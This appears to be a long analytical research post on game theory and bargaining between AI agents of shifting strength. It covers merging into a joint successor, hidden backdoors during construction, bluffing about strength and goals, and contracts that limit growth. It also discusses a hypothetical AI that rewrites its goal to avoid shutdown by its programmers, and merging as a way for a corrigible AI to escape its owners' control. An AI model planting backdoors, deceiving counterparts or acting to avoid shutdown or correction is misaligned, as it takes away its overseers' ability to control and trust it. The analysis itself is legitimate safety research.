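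Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives its own growth a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.3. If A grows, the new weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.45 to 0.15, which gives A 75 percent and B 25 percent. If A does not grow, the ratio is 0.05 to 0.35, which gives A 12.5 percent and B 87.5 percent. Beforehand, each agent expects a weight of about 69 percent on average. With logarithmic values, the weights are also the shares of income, and each agent, by its own beliefs, prefers this arrangement to a guaranteed half.

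In the merged system, A's weight goes up because A made the better prediction, under a rule that both agents wanted when they agreed to it. A weak agent that predicts well gains weight in the same way. In a contract that A can leave, by contrast, A's weight goes up because A has become strong enough to demand more. The merged system always maximises the same weighted sum of what A and B each expected at the start, and the shift from 50/50 to 75/25 is part of doing that.

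B may regret the bet after losing it, but the regret matters only if B can act on it. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), which develops the same theorem, suggests that making such bets explicit could attract more parties to a contract, provided that the parties remain willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. Two separate agents can't count on each other to remain willing. A joint successor removes this difficulty, because the loser has already handed over the means to break the contract.

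A will never grow separately once it has handed its assets to the successor, so the agents can't apply the rule directly to A's growth. They need to bet on something that will still happen, such as whether A's new research method passes a test that the successor runs. Critch's formula gives the successor no reason to rig the test. If both agents understand that a rigged test always succeeds, both would have predicted its success with certainty, so the result would not change the weights.

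Dai has questioned whether the weights need to shift at all. When a reader raised Critch's result, he answered that AIs able to merge would use decision procedures suited to merging, just as theorists already look for procedures that an agent would not want to change in itself. He suspected that his own updateless decision theory might already suit merging. An updateless agent follows the complete plan that looked best before it observed anything. Dai said he had not spent much time on the question. Like Critch's proof, his answer set aside uncertainty about facts that an agent could work out by thinking longer.

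He could be right, because one can say that A and B both give A's growth an even chance but care about the two possible futures to different degrees, instead of saying that they have different beliefs. A's utility then counts 1.8 times as much as usual if the growth comes and 0.2 times if it doesn't, while B's counts 0.6 times and 1.4 times. With equal and permanently fixed weights, the successor favours A by 1.8 to 0.6 after the growth, which is 75/25 again, and B by 1.4 to 0.2 without it. On this account, the dispute is more about how to describe the merged goal than about what it does, since B still ends up with a quarter if it was wrong about the growth.

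Repeated bets can leave an agent with much less weight. If three independent predictions like this one all come out A's way, the odds are 27 to 1 and B's weight is below 4 percent. B agreed to that risk because it thought the chance of losing all three was less than 3 percent.

### Whether a fixed weighted sum is fair enough

Some researchers think an arrangement that can leave one party with almost nothing is a poor model of a merger between parties that still distrust each other. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked on theories of agency, objects that a weighted sum can't respect each side's interests separately once they have merged. With linear values and equal weights, for instance, the successor is indifferent to how resources are divided between the agents, so the slightest incentive can make it favor either side. The agents might want it to value fairness between them, but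 neither original goal includes fairness, and a weighted sum can't add it. Ngo thinks this makes merging very risky for agents that can't foresee every situation their successor will face.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant traces the problem to the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer a gamble between X and a third option, Z, to the same gamble between Y and Z. A fair successor that must give one indivisible machine to either A's project or B's might be indifferent between the two but prefer a coin toss to choosing either outright, which the axiom forbids. Garrabrant argues that rational agents should be able to keep values like fairness because of earlier agreements, even when this violates the axiom.

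Defenders of the weighted sum answer that the agents should care only about the utility each expects from the merger as a whole. If another merger would give both a higher expected utility, they should choose that one. The agents can also mix any two plans by drawing lots at the start, so the set of results they can reach is convex, and each efficient point on its edge is the best available for some pair of weights. The weights alone pick out one result where the edge curves, but the agents also need a draw where it is flat. On this view, an agent that insists on fairness after the merger is asking for something that lowers both agents' expected utility beforehand.

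Splitting income evenly can sacrifice a lot when values are linear. Suppose the successor will learn how to make one side's projects four times cheaper, and each side is equally likely to benefit. If the successor always splits the income evenly, each agent expects 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 units of results per period, because income buys 2.5 times as much on average. If it gives everything to whichever side has become cheaper, each expects 0.5 × 4 = 2. Both agents prefer the second plan, although one of them will get nothing. Guaranteeing each side a fifth of the income would lower the expected result to 0.5 × 0.8 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 1.7. An agent that fears it has misjudged the odds might consider the guarantee worth that reduction.

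When the weights alone don't fix a division, Critch suggests altering the parties' utility functions very slightly so that the edge of the set curves everywhere, which gives the successor a reason to settle on one particular split. This works when the weights are exactly balanced. It does not protect an agent whose goal has come to take far more resources to serve, because a slight curve won't outweigh a large difference in the resources needed.

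Ngo replies that full efficiency usually requires trusting one decision-maker with control over everything, since two that act separately will sometimes choose actions that don't fit together. A couple could in principle do best if one spouse made every decision and gave full weight to the other's wishes. Few people would agree to that, because the other spouse would have no protection if the decision-maker stopped caring. Countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

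If A and B can build a successor and confirm what it will pursue, the efficiency argument is stronger, and they can express any concern about risk in their own utility functions before they merge. If they can't confirm this, or can't state their goals explicitly, Ngo's concern is more serious. They may then prefer a procedure that gives each of them some continuing control, even if it is less efficient. For example, when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses the first piece, neither has to trust the other or find out what the other wants. But a procedure that protects B by sharing control also leaves A with control it could use against B after growing, so the agents would again depend on an agreement that A might break.

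### Bluffing about strength, growth and goals

To combine their goals in a weighted sum, the agents must know each other's goals, and the weights depend on what each could do alone. Each agent has reasons to lie about both. Critch lists this among the problems his theorem leaves open, and notes that Alice may exaggerate how well she could do without a deal so that Bob will agree to give her goal a higher weight.

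If either agent can attack immediately, each gains by overstating its present strength. Raising A's believed chance of winning by 0.1 raises the least it can plausibly demand by eight percentage points. Suppose A claims a chance of 0.45, B claims 0.85, and each sticks to its claim. A demands at least 36 percent and B at least 68, which together exceed the whole. They can fight even though their true chances, 0.3 and 0.7, left a wide range of deals both could accept.

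Whether A should exaggerate its future growth depends on whether B can attack. If B can't, A risks nothing by exaggerating. An A that will reach 0.5 can secure 38 percent by waiting, but if B believes it will reach 0.7, it can ask for 53 percent. If B can attack, the same exaggeration is dangerous, because B would tolerate a rise to 0.5 but might go to war over a rise to 0.7. A then does better by hiding its prospects. B has to interpret A's statements without always knowing whether A thinks B can attack.

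Critch's rule for shifting the weights can also go wrong when one party has secrets, because it assumes that the parties have already taken account of each other's evidence. Suppose A is confident of its growth because the new method has already worked in private. B would then be taking a bet that it would have refused if it had known this, so it should ask why A is so sure before it accepts the odds. Critch expects parties in this position to trade, with one giving up some weight over the machine in return for what the other has seen.

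In an online exchange about whether AIs could merge safely, one participant argued that sufficiently rational AIs would never fight, because they would account for the losses from a possible war, and from the arms race before it, when they bargained. An AI with a button that could destroy half of what the other valued would receive a higher weight, and it would never need to press the button or build more weapons. Another participant replied with Fearon's two explanations for war between rational states. He thought superintelligent agents might solve the commitment problem but would still have reasons to keep secrets and exaggerate where war is a real possibility.

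The optimist proposed a way around this. The two agents could agree on how to check A's claim to a hidden advantage, and B could bind itself in advance to give A a larger share if the check confirmed it. They could even fight or simulate a small war over one percent of what they are dividing, and bind themselves to accept the result. His opponent suspected that agents whose secrets were enough to make them fight might also refuse the check. Others pointed out that revealing that an advantage exists can weaken it, and that the hidden advantage might be a way to cheat on the promise itself. B would also have to show A the program that binds it, which would expose B's own secrets. Each side would want an examiner that controlled everything relevant to the test, so they would have to build most of a merged system before they could start bargaining.

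The problem of showing evidence safely also arises outside war. *Conditional Recall* describes it as a commitment problem, because whoever receives information can't credibly promise not to exploit it. Patents make an invention public and let competitors design around it, and confidentiality agreements need costly monitoring and lawsuits. If A proves that it will grow by showing B its research method, B can copy the method and call off the merger. A and B would then improve at the same rate, A's chance would stay at 0.3, and the share A could secure by waiting would fall from 53 percent to about 23 percent. To be safe, A would have to bind B to the merger before showing it anything, but B wants to see the evidence before agreeing to the weights.

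An agent can misrepresent its goals as easily as its strength. A might claim that any share under 40 percent would be a catastrophe for it. If B demanded proof, A could rewrite itself to make the claim true, and a joint successor built from A's new goal would then treat a smaller share for A as a catastrophe. B could insist on evidence of what A wanted before the talks, such as records of how its developer trained it. This would help against a recent change if B could trust the records, but it can't fully solve the problem, because an agent capable enough to merge is probably also good at hiding what it wants.

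Two agents can account for a possible war in their bargaining when both can see the threats. They may still disagree about hidden threats, and a rival will sometimes disbelieve an agent that exaggerates. How much extra weight B will give A's goals because A expects to grow depends on what A can prove, and A may lose part of its advantage by proving it.

### Committing early or late

Two agents that know each other's strength could still fail to agree, because each can try to commit to its demand before the other does. Unconditional commitments are often useless. For instance, an agent that commits to cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma invites the other to defect. Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment can do better, but *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that they require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

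*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2026) describes what agents might do if they could make such commitments. Each agent eventually chooses a program to bargain for it. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other side will give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight over any disagreement. T is the moment when both agents first know which single program the other has committed to. After T, the programs exchange demands and state what they will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If not, each does what it said it would do, which may mean fighting.

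Most of the strategy comes before T, when an agent can do three kinds of thing:

- It can bind itself, either fully by choosing a program or partly by ruling some programs out. It might promise never to accept less than half, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor.
- It can open or close the channels through which it learns what the other has committed to.
- It can prepare, by thinking longer or by developing better ways to make its promises believable.

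An agent may want to make some partial commitments early, to influence its rival, and delay its final choice until it has learned more or can make a more sophisticated promise. While it waits, the rival may lock in a high demand to make it give way. The agent might therefore close its own communication channel, because the rival has no reason to make a demand that the agent can't hear. However, the rival may be doing the same.

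It may seem that B could always avoid a war by looking at A's demand before choosing its own. But programs can also take into account whether the other side looked first, and they can ask for more if it did. Suppose that B thinks A has locked in a demand of either 26 or 42 percent, with equal chances. If B chooses without looking, it has two sensible options:

- Demanding 58 percent is compatible with either demand and gives B 11.6.
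- Demanding 74 percent gives B 14.8 if A asked for 26, and otherwise leads to a war worth 11.2. On average this is worth 13.0.

B would do best if it could look without changing A's demand, because it could then match its own demand to A's and expect 13.2. But if A's program always asks for 42 percent from an agent that has looked, looking gives B only 11.6. B therefore does better by demanding 74 percent without looking and accepting an even chance of war. War can happen here even though neither agent has misjudged the other's strength, because B is uncertain about A's demand and has a reason to stay uncertain.

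*A high-level model of AI bargaining* leaves out private information and promises that the other side only half believes, so it describes better conditions than A and B are likely to have. It also leaves out reputation and covers only two agents at a time. Otherwise, it assumes less than most game theory. The agents need not maximise expected utility, commit at the same moment or have equal abilities. DiGiovanni also doesn't assume that they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is the best reply to the other's actual strategy. The lack of this assumption matters for the example because B's gamble made sense given what it believed about A, yet it would still end in war half the time.

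A's growth makes it harder for both agents to time their commitments. DiGiovanni allows the agents' abilities to change before T, and a fast-improving agent may soon be able to make promises that it can't make today. A therefore has reason to delay its final commitment, both to get better terms and to become better able to keep its word. B's threat to attack is strongest at the start, so B wants to commit while A still has to take the threat seriously. If A closes its channel to avoid hearing B's demand, B can't tell whether A is preparing an honest offer or waiting until it is strong enough not to need one. With a one-period rise to 0.7, B will attack rather than wait.

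## Carrying out a merger without being cheated

A merger protects B only once it is complete. While A and B are building a joint successor and moving their machines and money to it, each still has its own goal and some means of pursuing it, so either can cheat or back out. They face the commitment problem again, but only during the handover rather than for as long as A keeps growing.

How much this helps depends on how quickly the handover happens. If A's strength doubles every four months and B's every twelve, A's chance of winning would hardly move from 0.3 during a one-week handover. Over six months it would rise to 0.46, and fighting would be worth 7.4 to A. If A still had its machines by then, it would do better to abandon the merger and fight than to accept a 34 percent share worth 6.8.

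### Four steps, and what can fail at each

The participant in the online exchange who thought rational AIs would never fight also sketched a procedure for merging. The two agents bargain over the design of a joint AI, build it where both can watch, gradually move all their resources to it, and then shut themselves down. He thought neither would have to prove itself trustworthy, because they could arrange the steps so that any departure from the plan helped the other side. His opponent replied that almost every business deal he knew of had involved some cheating, and that the cheating took a new form each time. The first participant answered that humans need not work out the procedure themselves, because an AI could devise a very secure one. But B needs a procedure that is secure against A, and A may be better than B at designing procedures.

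A could use that advantage as soon as the agents discuss the design, by proposing one with a flaw that B can't see. B can insist on a design simple enough to check, though this may make the successor less capable. Alternatively, each agent can write its own version of every part, and the two can compare how the versions behave. Neither precaution helps if the agents understand the merged goal differently, which could easily happen with a phrase like "resources for A".

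The main danger during construction is a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets one side take control later. Dai's view that checking is easier at this stage is most convincing for a program written line by line. If the agents train the successor, as developers train today's language models, they could watch every step and still not know what goal the successor had learned. A could also have tampered with the chips, software tools or training data months before anyone started watching.

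B can accept some risk of an undetected backdoor, however. Even if B would lose everything to one, a 34/66 merger is worth more to B than attacking today as long as that risk is below about 15 percent. At 15 percent, the merger's expected value to B falls from 13.2 to about 11.2, the value of attacking. A has less to lose, so it can accept a risk of up to about 29 percent that B has planted a backdoor.

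The order in which the two agents shut down matters much less if the successor already controls all their assets. An agent that stays on for another hour then has no machines to use against anyone, and the successor keeps serving the goal of the agent that has stopped. But an agent that shuts down while its rival still controls assets is again relying on a promise.

The harder problem is a reserve that the successor never received, such as a hidden copy of A with machines of its own. The agents can write a penalty for this into the successor's goal, so that the successor will impose it. Suppose a secret reserve would raise A's expected result from 6.8 to 8.8, but if the successor found the reserve, it would cut A's share to 24 percent, worth 4.8. A then gains by hiding the reserve only if it thinks the chance of discovery is less than one half. The penalty can't deter A if the reserve is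 large enough to defeat the successor, and a small reserve that includes A's research methods might grow that large.

### Moving the assets in slices

Political scientists have studied a problem much like the gradual transfer. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) modelled two states that repeatedly divide a territory. In each round, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each side's chance of winning a war depends on how much land it held in the previous round, so a state that gives up land is weaker in the next round.

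The state giving up land never fights if the land can be finely divided and the chance of winning changes smoothly with the amount held. Giving up a slice weakens the state in the future but secures another round of peace, and some slice is always small enough that accepting its loss is as good as fighting.

The state giving ground may still end up with nothing. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the slice in each round is

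c(1 − δ)²

where c is the cost of war to the state that has to accept or fight. With δ at 0.95 and c at 2, half of the 4 that war destroys in the worked example, each slice is half a percent of the territory. A state that began with half the land would lose all of it in about 100 rounds. It would lose its land faster if war were more costly to it, and more slowly if it cared more about the future.

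The result also depends on how much strength land brings. If ten extra percentage points of territory add only five points to the chance of winning, and the other figures stay the same, the division settles at 70 percent for the state making the demands, from almost any starting point. If they add 20 points, the tipping point is 40 percent. A demanding state that starts above it eventually takes everything, and one that starts below it has to make concessions until it has about 10 percent left. Fearon found the same general patterns under almost any bargaining rules that always let both sides fight, as long as the land keeps moving in one direction.

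A sudden jump in power can still cause war. In Powell's model, if war destroys 20 percent of the prize and the side losing power makes the offers, war occurs when the jump exceeds 25 percentage points.

A and B have one advantage over Fearon's states, which is that they give their assets to the successor and not to each other. But suppose the successor can't defend itself, perhaps because they won't switch it on until the end. A will keep to the merger while its chance of winning a war is at most 0.425, since 16 × 0.425 = 6.8, and B will keep to it while its own chance is at most 0.825. Each will therefore keep to the merger even if its chance of winning rises by 12.5 points. The two rises add up to 25 points, the same as Powell's limit, because the total and the limit both equal the 4 that war destroys divided by the 16 that it leaves.

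These limits determine how far one agent can get ahead of the other in handing over its strength. If A has 30 units of strength, B has 70, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the strength still in play, A can hand over about 15 units before B has handed over any. B can hand over about 29 before A has handed over any. By taking turns, they can stay within the limits almost until the end. But however small the last transfer is, one agent will still have machines when the other has none, and it can then seize everything. Both can foresee this, so neither will agree to finish first.

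A successor that is already running and able to fight removes this difficulty. It would oppose whichever agent broke away, because the merged goal counts both agents' losses. The table assumes that A and B hand over the same fraction of their strength at the same time and that the successor fights alongside the agent that keeps the deal.

| Fraction handed over | Breaking away is worth to A (merger: 6.8) | Breaking away is worth to B (merger: 13.2) | Worth to A if its remaining strength suddenly quadruples |
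|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8 | 11.2 | 10.1 |
| 25% | 3.6 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

Without growth, both agents prefer the merger throughout, and breaking away becomes less attractive with each slice of assets transferred. With growth, an agent might gain by breaking away in the early stages. A breakthrough that made A four times stronger would tempt it to leave when a quarter of the assets had moved, but not when half of them had.

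B would therefore want A to hand over its research methods first, so that the successor could grow too. A has reason to hesitate, because B could attack the successor while it was still small and take the methods for itself. They would need to build the successor somewhere that neither could quickly overrun. They would also have to avoid sudden shifts in power, such as when a single password gives control of a whole data centre. They could split the password into two halves held by different parties, so that it works only when both are combined.

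If A has planted a backdoor, however, every slice that B hands over goes to A, as in Fearon's model. After a quarter of the assets had moved, A would control 47.5 of the 100 units of strength and could expect 7.6 from fighting, which is more than the merger offers it. Machines can change sides within minutes, so B would also have less time to react than a state in Fearon's model, which can fight before its rival has put the new land to use. Small first slices let B observe the successor's behaviour, but a well-made backdoor would do nothing until enough assets had moved.

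### Rewriting goals instead

If each agent rewrites its own goal, no assets have to move, but an agent that only pretended to rewrite its goal still has everything it needs to break the deal. In a gradual transfer, the successor becomes the trusted third party that the last two agents lack, whereas mutual rewriting creates no such party.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that rewrites its goal without asking anyone else to do the same. The AI wants only paperclips, and its programmers are thinking of turning it off because it is becoming more intelligent. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared being turned off, and that the programmers would probably know this. It therefore changes its goal to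 give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. This serves its old goal, because it can't make paperclips if it is turned off.

The AI later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips but no longer wants to, which is the result B would want from A. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent will usually change its goal to influence others only if it cares how they treat it and they can at least partly observe the change. If A had already become much more powerful than B, it would have little reason to change its goal.

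Later in the story, the AI joins coalitions of superintelligences that compete for the universe's resources. As any member becomes smarter, its partners calculate that it will find better ways to betray them. Each member therefore uses much of what it gains to develop new ways to change its goal so that the others will think it trustworthy, "falsely or not". Miller and colleagues offer no model of this fictional scenario, but the worry follows from the argument about A and B. If growth makes A better at deceiving an inspector, B will trust an old inspection less as A grows, so a rewriting that once satisfied B may not satisfy it for long.

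Rewriting only A's goal leaves A open to exploitation, even though A is the one that will later be tempted to renege. Suppose A adopts the merged goal, with logarithmic values and weights of 0.34 and 0.66, while B keeps its original goal. A now counts B's losses too, so war looks much worse to it. If B demanded 90 percent of the income, A would give in even if it were certain to win a war that destroyed 20 percent. Accepting scores about −0.85 on the merged goal, while winning and then dividing the remaining income 34/66 scores about −0.86. In a merger, B would either not want to make the demand or have no separate means of pressing it.

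The AI in the story protects itself from threats by making itself lose an enormous amount of utility if it ever yields to blackmail. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, concedes that blackmail is hard to define. An opponent that will not settle for less than 80 dollars out of 100 seems close to a blackmailer, but a café that refuses to hand over a coffee until the customer pays clearly is not. An A that refused every hard demand might end up in wars it could have avoided.

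The earlier version also suggests replacing the third party with a program that reads the code agents submit and reveals only their utility functions. Two rivals would still have to build a program they both trusted and make sure it read the code each agent was running. This is a smaller task than building a successor, but it involves the same opportunities for cheating.

Even an honest report of A's goal might not remain true. Miller and colleagues tell a story about an agent that changes its goal but first hides a virus near its code that will later change it back. The rewritten agent doesn't want this, so it searches for the virus, although it can't be sure that its former self didn't also give it false memories. A joint successor has the same reason to search for backdoors. As it grows more capable than the agents that built it, it should get better at finding them, so its growth helps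 B in this respect.

### Whether AI systems could merge at all

Merging assumes that someone can find an agent's goal and combine it with another's. Today's language models are neural networks, and if they have anything like a utility function, it may be spread across the same parameters as their knowledge and skills. Defenders of merging reply that nobody has to write the function down, because the agents can isolate the part of each network that scores outcomes and train a successor on a weighted average of the two scores.

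Averaging the two networks' scores might combine the goals, but the agents would have to put the scores on a common scale before they could agree on the weights. In searching for the highest score, the successor might also find strange outcomes that one of the networks scores wrongly.

An AI's goal may be impossible to isolate. Defenders answer that other AIs, nearly as capable but with separable goals, would then win out because they can merge and cooperate better. That is a prediction about which AIs will eventually be common, and it doesn't help A and B if they can't separate their goals now. A critic has also questioned whether cooperation is always an advantage, since in evolution a gene can do better by taking the benefits of cooperation without contributing. The defenders have in mind cooperation with some mechanism that makes it mutual, which A and B are still trying to build.

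Merging is also difficult for an AI whose owners want to keep control of it. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it allows people to correct it or shut it down. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that such an AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that is not corrigible in the same way. If B were corrigible and its owners could alter the successor, they could raise B's weight after A had handed over its machines. If they couldn't alter it, B would have escaped their control by merging. Dai saw this as a problem for AI safety, because AIs that people can control might lose out to AIs that are free to merge.

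Two AIs with the same owner avoid the conflict because the same people could correct the successor. Two different owners could agree to change the successor only jointly, but each would have to trust the other to keep the agreement. Giving each owner a separate off-switch would be worse, because either could threaten to stop the successor unless that owner got more. Owners may be able to take such disputes to court, which would weaken the objection, but a merger is also less necessary when courts can enforce agreements.

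Another objection is that AIs, which can't merge today, will probably gain the ability gradually, so people should see power concentrating in fewer hands and have time to respond. But a gradual process can still end with many AIs acting as one. Some of what this would take already exists, since a developer can send the same update to every copy of a model.

A and B need to merge before B feels it has to attack. Their method only has to bring the chance of an undetected backdoor below about 15 percent for B. If that takes a year and A will outgrow B in six months, they will have to rely on something else in the meantime.

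### Whether the merged goal lasts

Once the merger is complete, the successor can start improving itself. It judges any change to its goal by the goal it already has, so it will normally consider weights other than 0.34 and 0.66 worse, however capable it becomes.

Pressure from outsiders can still give a merged AI a reason to change its goal. In the earlier version of Miller and colleagues' paper, an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks both adopt a goal that weights the two equally. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave them with 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, while joining would produce 30 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under their shared goal, war is worth 10 and joining is worth 15, so both agree to join. The original paperclip maker has now agreed to two changes, each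 of which looked good at the time, and has ended up with a goal that treats paperclips as bad.

To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggest, the paperclip maker should have accepted the first change only along with a lasting refusal to make any further change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. Its partner might object to protecting only paperclips, since a later change could then erase the weight on thumbtacks. A and B could instead agree that their joint successor will change its goal only if neither original goal loses. Under this rule, though, the successor in the example would fight the war and make 10 thumbtacks instead of 30.

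Miller and colleagues expect much heavier losses where many AIs compete for the resources they need to survive. If they all have the same technology, if a slight disadvantage is fatal, and if they can't agree to limit the competition, each has to keep shifting weight from its original goal towards whatever makes it a better ally. The survivors might end up with nearly the same goal. Those conditions are extreme, and a successor with no rivals would escape them. But A and B should consider whether their successor will have rivals before they assume that the weights will last.

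The merged goal might also drift from one version of the successor to the next. While A and B still exist, they can inspect each new version and object. Once they have shut down, only the successor is left to check new versions. They could leave frozen copies of themselves with the power to block an upgrade, but a copy of A could then refuse every improvement until the successor gave A's goal more weight. Copies that can only report a problem are safer, but their reports help only if the successor, or someone strong enough to overrule it, acts on them.

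Finally, the successor may learn that one of the goals makes no sense. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then learns that heaven doesn't exist. If that happened to A's goal, a successor maximising the weighted sum would devote all its resources to B's goal, because no use of them would score better for A than any other. The agents could choose a replacement goal in advance, such as the nearest thing to A's aim that the successor can still pursue, but they would have to trust the successor's judgement about what is nearest.

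## Contracts built to survive a shift in power

Agents that can't merge their goals, or can't do it before A outgrows B, can still use a contract. The contract must be worth at least 11.2 to B today, or B will attack while B is strong. After A has grown, keeping the contract must be worth at least as much to A as fighting. The table compares four changes to the original deal.

| Change to the deal | What B expects from waiting | What B expects from attacking | Result |
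|---|---|---|---|
| A gives B all of today's income | 9.36 | 11.2 | B attacks |
| The shares always follow current power | 7.12 | 11.2 | B attacks |
| A's chance of winning stops at 0.5 | 12.40 | 11.2 | Peace holds |
| War destroys 30 percent of the stream instead of 20 | 10.69 | 9.8 | Peace holds |

In the second row the agents split the surplus equally. In the others B collects it, which is the most favourable case for peace.

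### Paying early, or keeping the terms up to date

If A compensates B early, B is still 1.84 short, because A has only today's unit to give. A richer third party could lend A the difference. But the lender would be relying on the kind of promise B refused, and it has no better reason to trust A unless it can force A to repay once A is stronger.

The agents could instead write a contract that adjusts as power shifts, with a formula that gives each of them its current lock-in value plus half the surplus. Contracts that either party is free to leave, like the loans between Indian villagers, also adjust when one party could do better outside. A would never gain by reneging, because the formula always gives it 2 more than fighting would. But B would get only 7.12, the same as if A had grown in secret. Because the contract leads to the outcome B fears, B attacks.

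Fixed-term agreements have the same weakness. Forethought suggests that the United States and China might begin with a deal covering only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, and negotiate the rest later. One precedent is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would turn out to be. A short term helps parties that are unsure what they are dividing, but it does little for B, which knows that A will be stronger at the renewal. Both agents might also race to improve their positions before the deal expires.

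### A ceiling on A's growth

With a ceiling of 0.5 on A's chance of winning, A can later secure 8 by force, and B's best deal today gives B 12.4 and A 7.6. A would expect only 4.8 from a war. When B makes the offers, any ceiling between about 0.32 and 0.58 leaves both agents better off than fighting, and how they share the gain depends on where the ceiling is set. B needs a lower ceiling if A will be able to bargain harder later.

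A ceiling that is only a promise doesn't solve the problem. Suppose A reaches 0.5 and then prepares to jump to 0.7. At that point, attacking is worth only 8 to B, while giving way could be worth as much as 9.36, so B would probably let the jump happen. Both agents know this before B signs, so B will treat the promised ceiling as a rise from 0.3 to 0.7 in two steps, which it would go to war to prevent.

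B could make its threat believable by handing the decision to a machine. Forethought describes AI systems that would retaliate against a violation, in proportion to the offence, even after retaliation no longer made sense. If B installed such a program and A could inspect it, A would gain nothing by growing past 0.5, since the growth would trigger a war at the old odds. For this to work, A would have to believe that B couldn't switch the program off at the last moment, and the program would have to notice A's growth before it was complete.

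### Bargaining over power itself

The more direct remedy is for A to give up some of the strength that frightens B. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asked why rising states don't always do this. In the usual models, two states divide a territory while their power changes for reasons outside the negotiation. In Chadefaux's model, each offer proposes a split of both the territory and a stock of capabilities, such as weapons. The distribution of capabilities in one period determines each side's chance of winning in the next.

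With that addition, he proved that war never occurs in equilibrium, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been. Such a concession limits what A will be able to do, so B doesn't have to rely on A's promises. In the worked example, if A gives up enough to keep its chance at 0.3, the original 34/66 contract holds.

States have made bargains like this. By the end of the First World War, the United States had announced that it would build a navy second to none, and Britain could see that it would soon fall behind. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Americans destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951, France and Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority, which could fine violators but had no force of its own. Chadefaux thinks its monitoring still gave early warning of any attempt to rearm, and that Germany's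 economy could grow without alarming France. He also suspects that such bargains are more common than the record shows, because states often hold back from growth they expect to provoke a rival.

The proof makes strong assumptions about observing and limiting growth. It assumes that both sides know everything relevant, including how capabilities translate into a chance of winning. They can divide the capabilities as finely as they like, and a transfer takes effect once the other side has accepted it. Nothing outside the negotiated stock affects power. For A and B, this means B can see all of A's machines and models, and the negotiated stock includes any private improvement in A's software.

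Software is the hard part of such a contract, because A can't give up knowledge the way a navy scraps a ship. Chadefaux answers a similar objection about morale and military doctrine by pointing out that they win wars only in combination with material resources, so a state can offset gains in them by giving up material. Suppose an agent's strength is the square root of the product of its number of machines and the quality of its methods. If A's methods become four times better, its strength doubles, and A can cancel the gain by giving up three quarters of its machines. To cancel another improvement of the same size, it would have to give up three quarters of the remaining machines.

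Those machines also earn A's income. Chadefaux calls this the hardest case, since a side then can't give up power without giving up wealth, and he doubts that China, for instance, would slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. He found that bargaining can then fail if the two sides differ in patience. The declining side needs a large payment now to make up for its weaker position later. A patient rising side can accept this because its growth will repay it, but an impatient one won't wait. A would be an impatient rising side if it expected its developer to replace it within months and didn't care about its successor.

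AI agents have an option that few states have had. A can give B a copy of its research methods and keep using them itself, so that both improve at the same rate without destroying anything. But if the methods work better on a large stock of machines, B will pull further ahead, and A will be the one that has to fear losing power. Chadefaux describes the same problem for capabilities that come only in large units, where the smallest concession that would satisfy one side is big enough to alarm the other.

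In another version of the model, with three states, a state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against the other, with which it must also divide territory. If the second dispute matters more, or a war with the first neighbour would do little damage, the state may prefer to fight rather than disarm. Among many competing AI agents, A may have to stay strong enough to face others even if it wants peace with B. A change of leader can also undo a schedule of reductions, and each new release of an AI agent could have the same effect.

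Forethought proposes a bargain for great powers that is close to Chadefaux's, in which both sides grow in proportion and retaliate against small violations. It says cooperation can last if each side's resources are observable, no single violation would be decisive, and both are patient. It also warns that the technologies needed for a decisive breakaway might be relatively easy to accumulate in secret. A balanced-growth deal between A and B would also depend on each being able to observe the other's strength, so it would be safer if that strength came mainly from data centres, which are hard to hide, than from algorithms.

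### Making war more expensive

The agents could deliberately raise the loss from war to 30 percent, enough to make a deal possible. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. Forethought suggests that rivals in AI might likewise want to preserve a way to disable each other's systems by sacrificing their own.

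The extra damage has to remain possible after A has grown. Suppose a war today would destroy 30 percent, but a stronger A could later win while losing only 5 percent. A could then secure 0.7 × 19 = 13.3, so A's best offer to B today would fall to 7.37. B would attack, and the two would be further from a deal than if they had never built the device. The safest arrangement would put the destructive mechanism inside the thing they are dividing, so that anyone who seized it by force would damage it.

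This makes every mistake more harmful. A false alarm that sets off a 30 percent loss hurts both agents, and an agent that controls the mechanism can threaten to use it unless it gets a larger share.

### Deposits and outside enforcers

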